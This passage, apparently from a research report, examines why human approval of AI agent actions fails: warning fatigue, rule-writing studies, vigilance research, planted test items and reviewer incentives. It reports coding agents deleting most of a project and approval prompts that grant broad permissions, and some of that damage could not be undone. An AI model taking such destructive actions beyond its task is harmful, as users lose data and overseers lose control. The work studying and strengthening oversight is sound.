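The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with AI review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in every group.

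#### "Ask" was the usual rule

The 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule leaves the decision to a later prompt. The "ask" rules turned 199 of the 245 overreach actions into prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, people had explicitly approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let the other 15 through.

Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked them without hindering the tasks. Only 10 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow", and 36 of the 70 private-information actions went ahead. If everyone had chosen "never" for this category and otherwise behaved the same, the group would have blocked 54% of all overreach, about as much as the group with AI review.

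Participants didn't know that, because they were writing a general rule for a day they hadn't seen. The other three categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so a "never" rule could block something necessary, and the group's "never" rules blocked 11 such actions. People might have been more willing to commit themselves if the categories had been narrower, such as "messages to people I haven't written to before".

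#### Why the rule-writers approved more

People who had written rules approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they saw in prompts, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Some of this gap exists because the people most opposed to an action could block it with a "never" rule, which left more permissive people to answer the prompts. But that can't explain the lower protection overall, because the 39.6% in the table already includes every action that a "never" rule blocked.

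The prevalence effect doesn't explain it either. Overreach made up 52% of the rule-writers' prompts and 39% of the prompts in the group that approved everything, so the rule-writers should have found it easier to notice. They may have felt they had already dealt with safety when they wrote their rules, or taken a prompt as a sign that the rules were working. Yan didn't ask for their reasons, and the designs differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

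People sometimes welcome actions that go beyond the task. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and participants across the three groups approved it in 90% of prompts. Excluding that call, the rule-writers still approved 61% of overreach prompts, and the people who decided on everything approved 32%. Some approvals also contradicted participants' earlier answers. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had answered "never" to a similar example before the task and later saw the action in a prompt, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

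However, people in all three groups rated their control as high, with no reliable difference between the groups. A company that asked its users whether they felt in control of their agents would have missed the weaker protection.

#### How far to trust the result

The comparison is only partly randomised. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited 19 more for the rules group alone because it was small, bringing it to 35. In the original sample, the rule-writers blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved every action, so the later recruits didn't create the result. But that estimate comes from 16 rule-writers, and its confidence interval runs from 10 to 40 points.

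The original groups had 34, 44 and 16 people, which would be surprisingly uneven if each design had an equal chance of being assigned. More people may have abandoned the rules version before finishing, perhaps because of the extra step. If so, those who finished could differ from the other groups even though people were assigned at random.

Participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation that couldn't cost them money or expose their messages. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well people would catch one dangerous action in 1,000. Yan showed the actions in two orders and adjusted for order, but didn't analyse whether people were more likely to approve an overreach action that came late in the day.

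The rules also had an advantage in the study that they wouldn't have in practice, because Yan had fixed in advance which category each action belonged to. In a real product, software has to work out that a tool with a technical name can delete something. Yan built such a system with an AI model and simulated "never" rules for each type of action. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have covered, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. It could become a user's first safeguard, but a "never delete" rule may not stop every tool that can delete something.

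### Reports of damaged files

Yan's participants couldn't lose anything. To study what happens on people's own computers, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports covered 13 coding agents and came from places such as GitHub, social media and product forums. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrating any effect.

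The researchers looked for causes in the AI model, the surrounding software and the user's review, and a report could have more than one cause. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. Some reports had both problems.

A user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had wanted to permit one job, but the change permitted deletions in general and stayed in effect.

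Approval prompts can lead to this kind of mismatch. Zhong and colleagues describe a case where Codex wanted to replace one word in one file. It asked permission to run a long script, and one of the answers offered was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". `sed -i` can rewrite any file the agent can change. A short command can be just as hard to judge, because approving `python3 setup.py` means approving whatever code that file contains.

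Mistakes are often hard to reverse. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where the researchers could tell whether the effects were reversible, 40% had effects that nobody could undo. Another 29% needed substantial work to repair, such as restoring a backup.

These reports are good evidence of how blanket approval can go wrong, but not of how often it does, because people seldom post publicly about sessions in which they approved everything and nothing went wrong. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, which is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks. Comparing these figures can't show how much risk the practice adds, because they cover different products and periods, and some of the reports don't describe a session at all. To compare the rates of damage, researchers would need the number of sessions with and without automatic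 approval, for similar work.

### Access reviews

Businesses had trouble with bulk sign-off long before they had AI agents. In an access review, also called an access certification, a manager goes through a list of employees and confirms or withdraws their access to systems. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) used interviews to identify what makes this difficult. The problems included the reviews' scale, technical complexity and frequency, as well as human error and exceptional cases. To judge each entry, a reviewer needs to know the employee's job and current access, and how the company's access policy has changed over time.

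Jaferian and colleagues then designed an interface called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made the review more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced accuracy in another. Similarly, the log interface tested at Microsoft helped people reject wrong answers sooner but not more often.

Some companies have switched off the "select all" button in their access-review software so that managers can't approve everyone so quickly, according to a commentary in SecurityWeek. A manager can still click every box without reading, and she learns nothing about the employees from the extra clicks.

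ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* recommends concentrating on high-risk users instead. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage IT systems, suggests reviewing high-risk access every quarter and read-only access once a year. It also suggests reviewing access whenever someone's role changes, which breaks the work into smaller batches and gives the manager a reason to look. A company could handle standing rules for agents the same way, reviewing `python *` every quarter and `git log *` once a year. As with the list of forty rows, this works only if the company ranks the risks correctly.

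Access reviews are only partly comparable to agent approvals, because the access rights under review are already in force. A manager who approves them without reading leaves things as they were. If she wrongly withdraws access, a colleague can't work and will complain. But an unnecessary right may stay in place without either of them noticing, so the feedback she gets favours approval.

### Cigna's batch denials

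People can also approve refusals in bulk. The US health insurer Cigna faces two lawsuits over software called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). In the California case, the patients' side says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used it to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the suit began in July 2023 and alleges that Cigna rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires.

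If the allegations are true, the doctors acted like a developer who approves forty rows without opening them. The software made a recommendation on each claim, and a doctor's signature turned the whole batch into decisions. A record of which claims the doctors opened, and for how long, would be the most direct evidence of whether they reviewed them. The number of denials alone can't show this, and neither can approval rates.

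Cigna replied in court that some of the patients had sued too late and that three of them couldn't claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. It supported its case with a sworn statement from one of its doctors. Judge Dale Drozd accepted the argument about the three patients and dismissed some claims as too late, but let part of the case continue. Neither point establishes how carefully Cigna's doctors reviewed the insurance claims.

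Both sides were still gathering evidence on 24 August 2026, when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The named plaintiffs are Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were still questioning witnesses, some of them for both this case and the second lawsuit, which is in Connecticut. They asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to argue that the case should proceed as a class action, on behalf of other patients as well. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

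## What studies of single warnings and short sessions fail to predict

Many experiments on warnings show each participant only one. A typical study gives people a task involving a bottle of drain cleaner or a web page, shows them a warning, and records whether they heed it over the next few minutes. Reviewing an agent's work for an afternoon differs from this in at least six ways. In the table, "too optimistic" means that the study would predict more care than agent reviewers are likely to show.

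| Typical single-warning study | Agent review | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | Dozens of prompts a day | Too optimistic |
| A short session | Hours of prompts, or months of logs | Too optimistic for prompts, unclear for logs |
| No history of false alarms | Nearly every prompt concerns a safe action | Too optimistic |
| A clear hazard | An ordinary-looking command such as `npm run migrate` | Too optimistic |
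| An immediate response | A warning some time before the decision, or a log that someone reads after the damage | Too optimistic |
| No competing work | The developer's own work | Too optimistic |

In an app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, adherence to warnings declined over three weeks, which a test of only the first warning would have missed. Delay also matters, since a reminder on the product increased compliance in Smith's study even among participants who had spent longer with the manual. Competing work matters as well. In a study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people were good at catching a consistently reliable system's failures only when they had no other task.

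Laboratory studies can also be too pessimistic, because the participants usually have nothing of their own to lose.

### Browser warnings in the laboratory and at home

A web browser shows an SSL warning when it can't verify a website's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has only made a configuration mistake. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues found that 55% of laboratory participants who saw this warning in Firefox when visiting their bank's website continued anyway. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly later version of Firefox, and 80% continued.

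*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to browser warnings on their own computers. It covered 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly from May and June 2013, among users who had agreed to share data. The table shows how often people continued past each kind of warning. Malware warnings are about sites that spread harmful software, and phishing warnings are about sites that trick people into giving away passwords.

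| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Firefox users continued past 33% of SSL warnings at home, a much lower rate than in Sotirakopoulos's laboratory study. Mozilla had reworded the warning between the two studies, and the 33% comes from only about 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions of Firefox. But 46% of the laboratory participants said they had continued because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In an earlier experiment by Schechter and colleagues, all 57 participants saw the same warning, which avoids the problem of changed wording. Overall, 53% continued to the bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

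These comparisons are a reason to think that developers working on their own projects would block more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. So manual approval isn't reliable even when users have something to lose. But the analysis can't show how many dangerous prompts people caught, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

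#### How rare browser warnings are

The field data come from people who seldom saw a warning. Chrome showed 16.7 million SSL warnings on 4.5 million installations in about five weeks, an average of fewer than four for each installation that showed any. Google (2025) tested a setting that warns people about insecure connections to public sites. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Anthropic writes that developers make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day when they answer permission prompts. At 50 a day, a developer would answer about as many prompts in a day as Google's median user would see warnings in a year.

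Even at these low rates, frequent warnings seem to get less attention. The most common SSL error in Chrome, an untrusted certificate issuer, caused 56% of warnings, and users continued past 82% of those. Expired certificates caused 18%, and users continued past 57%. Half of the users who continued past an untrusted issuer warning did so within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but an expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work, so it may surprise people more.

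The behavior of average browser users may also be a poor predictor of how developers behave. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt take to be more technically skilled, continued past 18% of Firefox's malware warnings and 35% of its phishing warnings, compared with 7% and 9% for Windows users. But Linux users were less likely than Windows users to continue past Chrome's malware warnings, so skill doesn't always make people more likely to continue.

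#### Saved decisions change the rate

The SSL rates for Firefox and Chrome may differ partly because Firefox by default saved a user's decision to continue and didn't warn again about the same certificate, while Chrome warned every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox would show two warnings and record one continuation (50%), while Chrome would show ten and record nine (90%), although the person behaved the same way.

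Standing rules affect approval rates for agents in the same way. If the shop's developer had approved all 12 test runs individually, she would have added 11 approvals to her record without being any less careful. A company that compares approval rates between teams should therefore check how many rules each team has saved.

### Reminders that doctors see every day

Doctors who use electronic health records are in a situation closer to the developer's, because they see similar alerts for years. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. The software showed them 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician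 received about 4,200 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them.

For clinicians, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14% with four and about 10% with five. Separately, each five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate.

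The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, which counts against general tiredness as the main cause. Ancker and colleagues think clinicians struggled to pick out the useful reminders among so many useless ones. Their study compares different clinicians, so unmeasured differences between their patients could explain part of the pattern. However, a systematic review they cite found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

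#### New reminders did not fade

If clinicians ignored reminders because of habituation, they would have accepted a new reminder often at first and less often later. Ancker and colleagues had at least six months of data on six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination of older patients, who may have been vaccinated elsewhere by the end of the season.

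The clinicians had already seen thousands of reminders before the six new ones appeared, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the app-store experiment. If they had become used to the format, their response could have been low from the first day, as we would expect from the research on ordinary notifications. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation to clinical alerts seems to occur in some settings, but six reminders are too few to show when it occurs.

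#### An ignored alert isn't always a mistake

Clinicians who declined a reminder the first time declined 88% of later repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first one. They may have stopped reading the reminders or had a good reason to decline that still applied. Nobody checked whether reminders were declined appropriately, so we can't tell from the acceptance rates how many patients were harmed.

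Removing useless alerts can also make people look more attentive even if their behavior hasn't changed. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before the hospital withdrew irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. If 50 of every 100 original alerts were irrelevant and the pharmacists overrode all 50, removing them would leave 43 overrides among 50 alerts, or 86%, with no change in how the pharmacists treated the remaining alerts. A company that removes harmless approval prompts could see its approval rate fall for the same reason.

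False alarms can do more damage than repeated reminders. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews research on devices that alert staff when a patient's condition seems to worsen. Of 48 studies of alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Some staff ignored alarms after too many false ones, and others avoided them or turned them off. Developers can similarly switch to a mode that bypasses permission checks, and a study with a single warning can't measure how many would.

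### A browser game and a longer coding session

In 2026 a blogger published a game in which the player spends 60 seconds approving or denying a coding agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of about 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed 34% of the threats. Anthropic's testers, who worked in longer sessions, missed 86%.

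It would be easy to conclude that long sessions make people two and a half times as likely to miss a threat. But Anthropic's testers missed 83% even early in their sessions, so length can't explain most of the gap. The two groups also differed in many other ways:

| | Browser game | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| People | Anyone who found the game online | Paid professional testers |
| Instructions | Tell dangerous commands from harmless ones | Do a coding study, with the real purpose hidden |
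| Time pressure | A 60-second clock and a score | No stated time limit |
| Threats | About 34% of commands | One per session |
| After a mistake | A penalty and a short freeze | No harm, because the command never ran |
| Type of threat | 37 commands, some obvious and some disguised | Commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous |

The last row makes the gap harder to explain, because players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, which are probably the closest match to those in Anthropic's test. But scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue*, the post that introduced the game, had told players they were the last line of defence. People who played several times could also learn which commands were dangerous, and a few submitted fake scores.

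The rarity of threats alone could explain the whole gap. If d′ is the same in both groups, the fall from 66% to 14% of threats caught corresponds to a criterion about 1.5 higher, since z(0.66) is about 0.4 and z(0.14) is about −1.1. If the testers' dangerous command was one of 50 prompts, the ratio of safe to dangerous commands was about 25 times as high as in the game. To minimise expected loss, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who moves from the game to that session should raise her criterion by ln(25)/2, or about 1.6. This doesn't show that rarity was the cause, because the difference in instructions may have mattered as much. Testing both sets of instructions at both threat rates could separate the two effects.

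#### What the game can show

Comparisons within the game are more useful, because the instructions and the clock were the same for every command. Players approved `npm run analyze` 65% of the time, more often than any other threat. The log just above the prompt showed the command's script, which sent data to an outside address. Players missed the three threats of this kind 53% of the time, compared with 28% for other attacks that steal data in a similar way.

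The shop's developer had the same problem with `npm run migrate`. A study that tested only commands such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on a computer, would have been misleading about how well she would do.

The game also shows that players can reach a high detection rate by blocking many safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which usually just deletes old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A developer who blocked safe commands that often at work would probably soon turn the prompts off.

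According to scalex.dev, players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands and then more towards the end, which might be fatigue. But the clock was also running out, and according to the post, players may have rushed to fit in a few more commands. A short session can therefore produce a decline in performance at the end that is unrelated to what happens over an afternoon.

### A million women's mammograms

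The largest test of the vigilance decrement in real work found no significant fall in detection.

In England's breast-screening programme, two specialists, called readers, separately examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They usually go through a batch of about 35 women in the same order, so if both become less attentive, they do so on the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether reversing the order for the second reader would help. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or the opposite order. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres.

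Earlier records had suggested that reversing the order might reveal five more cancers per 10,000 women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from two fewer cancers per 10,000 women to four more, which excludes the predicted five.

Reversing the order could have failed for reasons unrelated to attention. At most centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, and 13% of the women in the opposite-order group didn't have their mammograms read as planned. But the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid the first decision. First readers were also about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman as in the first, though the share of women they recalled fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over those 40 women.

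#### Longer sessions

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which might be too short for a decline to show. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the same trial's data to follow readers as they examined up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most readers over two hours. The researchers also counted cancers that caused symptoms within three years, to find cases readers had missed.

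Detection did not fall significantly, but the recall rate dropped from 4.7% to 3.2% and the average time per woman from 74 to 55 seconds. Readers recalled more women again after a break. This pattern fits readers applying a stricter criterion for recall and searching for less time.

However, the data are consistent with a modest decline in detection. In the researchers' model, each five additional women multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, that is a fall of about 8%, with a range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A stricter criterion alone could cause a fall of about 8%. If a reader who catches 80% of cancers reduces her false alarms from 3.9% to 2.5% with the same d′, signal detection theory predicts that she will catch 74%. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, cancer detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases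 and false alarms fell by 19%.

#### Why the readers held up

Several features of the job probably protected the mammogram readers. The images stay on the screen, and readers set their own pace and breaks. They examine at least 5,000 women a year, know what they are looking for and have their results audited. They also recall nearly five women for every cancer they find. Because their threshold for recall is so low, becoming a little stricter mostly removes false alarms.

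The pace of work may matter most. The 2024 paper describes a study of airport screeners in which those who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Detection declined over time only when bags arrived quickly. But the paper identifies only four earlier studies of time on task in real work, so evidence from outside laboratories is limited, and some of it shows a decline.

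A colleague who audits agent logs could have many of the same advantages if the company trains her, lets her set her own pace and tells her what she missed. In that case, laboratory experiments on vigilance may underestimate how well she would do. The developer has few of these advantages, since she is trying to finish her own work and isn't searching for danger. Users also refuse only 3% of prompts to begin with, so if she becomes more reluctant to refuse, she has fewer mistaken refusals to give up before she starts approving dangerous actions.

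### What carries over to agents

Some findings from single-warning studies do hold up when people see warnings in ordinary life, though often only in direction and not in size.

The best evidence supports stating the specific problem in the warning itself. Chrome named the certificate error in the main text of its SSL warning, and the share of users who continued varied by 24 percentage points across common errors. Firefox put the same information behind a link and in a second window. Nobody in the sample opened the link, and the share who continued from the second window varied little across common errors, from 80% to 88%. The browsers differed in other ways, but the pattern agrees with Frantz's finding about explicit wording on labels. It supports naming the live database and the lost notes in the developer's prompt rather than behind a "details" link.

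The evidence that legibility helps in long sequences is weaker. The game showed players the script behind `npm run analyze`, yet about two-thirds approved it. Players had to interpret a line of code under time pressure to work out that it sent data elsewhere. A sentence such as "This script sends project data to an outside server" would probably have helped, but the game didn't compare the two versions.

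The label experiments and clinicians' own accounts support placing a warning beside the action. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians describe quickly dismissing alerts that appear as soon as they open a patient's record, because they opened it for some other purpose. But even a well-placed warning can fail if it is seldom useful. In the records that Ancker and colleagues studied, drug alerts were part of the prescribing software, yet clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them. They accepted far more of the reminders that usually appeared when they opened the record. The drug alerts and reminders concerned different matters, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of placement.

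Extra clicks seem to deter people less than designers expect. Chrome's users continued past malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning, and that another click is unlikely to change their minds. Adding "Are you sure?" to the developer's migration prompt would therefore probably help less than naming the database.

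## What can keep human review effective

A prompt that names the live database may still be one of dozens the developer answers that day. Companies can also change how many decisions she makes, who shares the work, what reviewers gain from doing it well, and whether software checks the action first.

### Asking less often

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each action she reviews beyond a certain number:

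r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that she catches a dangerous action, and ℓ is the number of actions she has reviewed so far. C is her capacity, the number of actions she can review before r starts to fall. The slope is how much r falls with each further review, and r_min is its minimum. With a capacity of 25, a slope of 0.02 and an r_min of 0.2, her chance of catching a dangerous action is 100% through the 25th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th on.

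In the model, software scores the risk of each action, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to the reviewer. Dangerous actions get through if the software allows them or if the tired reviewer approves them. With a lower threshold, the software allows fewer dangerous actions, but the reviewer misses more because reviewing harmless actions also uses up her capacity. Between the 25th and the 65th review, each review lowers her chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points. Ten harmless prompts before the migration could lower her chance of stopping it from 80% to 60%.

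Turan ran the model on 125 actions:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even under the best policy, the reviewer becomes fatigued. With a capacity of 25, she reviews 80 actions, and her reliability is at its lowest for about the last 15. The number of misses is also high because Turan chose mostly hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking.

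The order of the actions matters too. In this model, reviewing everything would do no harm if the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, because adding safer ones at the end of her queue wouldn't make her any worse at reviewing the earlier ones. Approval prompts appear in the order the agent works, but a company can sort a list of changes or a queue of finished logs by risk.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and acknowledges that the result that reviewing everything is worse depends on this assumption. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, but Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even early in their sessions. Turan reports that three AI personas acting as reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, but this gap doesn't show how much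 human reviewers would disagree.

Some evidence from clinical practice suggests that fewer requests help. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, although the study compared different clinicians with one another. Removing harmless prompts also makes dangerous ones a larger share of those that remain, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts without anyone having to judge each action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed approval. Someone has to set up the sandbox, and it doesn't protect the files inside it. The shop's developer would still get a prompt for the migration.

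### Planting test items

Airports use threat image projection to test baggage screeners during their normal work. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Supervisors learn how many threats each screener catches without waiting for a real threat.

A company could do the same with approval prompts, as Anthropic did in its experiment with paid testers. For log reviewers, the company could insert altered copies of old logs into the queue.

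Planted items also mean that reviewers see threats more often. This improved detection when Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested airport officers, but the test was short and used far more threats than a company would want to plant.

Signal detection theory suggests that planted items lead reviewers to refuse more safe actions. The earlier reviewer, with a d′ of 2, faces one real danger in 1,000 actions and treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With her best criterion, she stops 31% of dangerous actions and 0.6% of safe ones. If the company adds one planted danger for every 50 actions and she adjusts fully to the new rate, she will stop about 85% of dangerous actions but also about 17% of safe ones. At 50 prompts a day, she will mistakenly refuse about eight actions daily.

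The extra caution is worthwhile only if missing a real danger does more harm than about 300 false alarms. If a false alarm wastes two minutes, the miss would have to take more than ten hours to fix. Planting dangers this often would therefore make sense for an agent with access to the live database, but not for one that works on a copy the developer can restore in an hour.

Measuring one reviewer's performance accurately takes a long time. If she stops 16 of 20 planted dangers, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and collecting those 20 results at one test a day takes about a month.

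The tests can also mislead if reviewers learn to recognise them. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) suggest either adding a controlled error to an AI's output or reusing mistakes the AI actually made. Real mistakes are harder to tell from ordinary work, but there may not be enough of them. Both methods test only for dangers somebody has already thought of or seen.

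### Breaks, rotation and second readers

Breaks helped in Mackworth's clock test. Mammogram readers also recalled more women after a break, but that isn't the same as finding more cancers.

In the app-store experiment, a break of a day or more offset the decline in attention from about 29 warnings. If that figure applied to a developer who answers 50 prompts a day, a day off would undo about three-fifths of one working day's decline. If she answered only ten a day, it would undo almost three days' decline. Breaks would therefore help more once the company had removed unnecessary prompts.

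European aviation rules have traditionally limited screeners to about 20 minutes of viewing X-ray images at a time, but in the airport study described earlier, screeners who chose their own breaks did as well in one-hour sessions. Letting log auditors stop when they need to may also work as well as a fixed timetable, as long as the backlog doesn't force them to keep going.

Rotation lets one reviewer rest while a fresh one takes over. In Turan's model, with a capacity of 25 and dangerous actions spread evenly, one person reviewing all 125 actions would miss about 52% of the dangerous ones, while three people taking turns would miss about 7%. Anthropic's results suggest a much smaller benefit, because even testers early in their sessions blocked only 17% of dangerous commands, compared with 5% after 50 or more prompts. A replacement also has to learn what the agent is doing. Someone who takes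 over at action 40 may not know that the developer never asked the agent to remove the note column.

A second reviewer helps most when they make different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each catch 80% of dangerous actions independently, together they will catch 96%. If each wrongly stops 2% of safe actions, together they will stop almost 4%, and the company pays for two reviews.

Adding reviewers can't make a weak review effective. If each person catches 13.6% of dangers, as Anthropic's testers did, two would together catch 25% and five would catch 52%. Those figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but people who see the same uninformative prompt will probably miss the same dangers. Giving the second reviewer different information, such as the output of the previous command, may help more than repeating the same prompt. Reversing the second reviewer's reading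 order is even easier, but it didn't increase cancer detection in the English mammogram trial.

### Paying people to look

Reviewers may also stop looking because checking isn't worth the effort to them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an analysis by the school's professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI makes fewer mistakes, employers have to pay more to keep people checking it. An employer might then rationally accept occasional failures, delay using the AI, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

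Yin and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who makes an effort e catches an error with probability q(e). The final result is correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

If the employer pays R for each correct result, the worker earns at most R · p · q(e) more by checking, because checking only helps when the AI is wrong. R therefore has to grow in proportion to 1/p to keep her checking.

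Suppose a reviewer considers the effort of reading a prompt equivalent to losing 5 cents, and reading always reveals any danger. If one prompt in 60 is dangerous, the company must pay her $3 per correct decision to make reading worthwhile. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, it must pay $50. Nearly all her decisions would be correct even without reading, and the company pays for those too, so it would spend about $50,000 to catch one danger.

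More complicated payment rules can't remove the problem if they depend only on how often the final result is correct, but Yin and colleagues prove only that the cost of these rules must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. For a risk-neutral worker, that minimum rises by a factor of 1.7 as the error rate falls from one in 60 to one in 1,000, whereas the simple payment rises almost 17-fold. The proof therefore doesn't rule out another rule that would be affordable at realistic error rates.

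#### A bonus for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying workers for catching planted errors, because the employer can choose how common those errors are. If one prompt in 50 is a planted danger, a $2.50 bonus for each one caught is just enough to make reading worthwhile for the reviewer in the example. The bonuses cost about $50 per 1,000 prompts, no matter how rare real dangers become.

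The worker in the theory corrects the AI's answer, so she earns the bonus only by finding the right one. But a reviewer who can only allow or deny actions could collect every bonus by denying everything. To prevent this, a company would have to deduct money for each safe action she denied, or pay for correct approvals too. The theory also assumes that workers know the error rate and weigh effort only against money, although many people have other reasons to do careful work.

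Incentives matter more for a colleague who audits logs than for the shop's developer, who isn't paid per prompt and has a reason to protect her own database. They matter especially if the colleague's manager counts only how many logs the colleague finishes.

Paying reviewers to look for problems works better than blaming them for the ones they miss. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They recommend that companies assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. An auditor who finds entry 43 needs to be able to suspend the agent's access to the database as well as file a report.

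### Narrower permissions that people can reuse

A standing rule means fewer prompts but often allows too much. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a permission system designed to make reusable permissions narrower. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools such as email and file storage.

ConLeash describes each action by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action does. When an agent first asks to search a sales folder, the user can allow searches of one file or of the whole folder. Later searches within that limit run without a prompt, but a search of the user's home directory triggers a new prompt. The user can also write a rule in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside this project to external recipients", and ConLeash enforces it even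 if the user has allowed emails in general.

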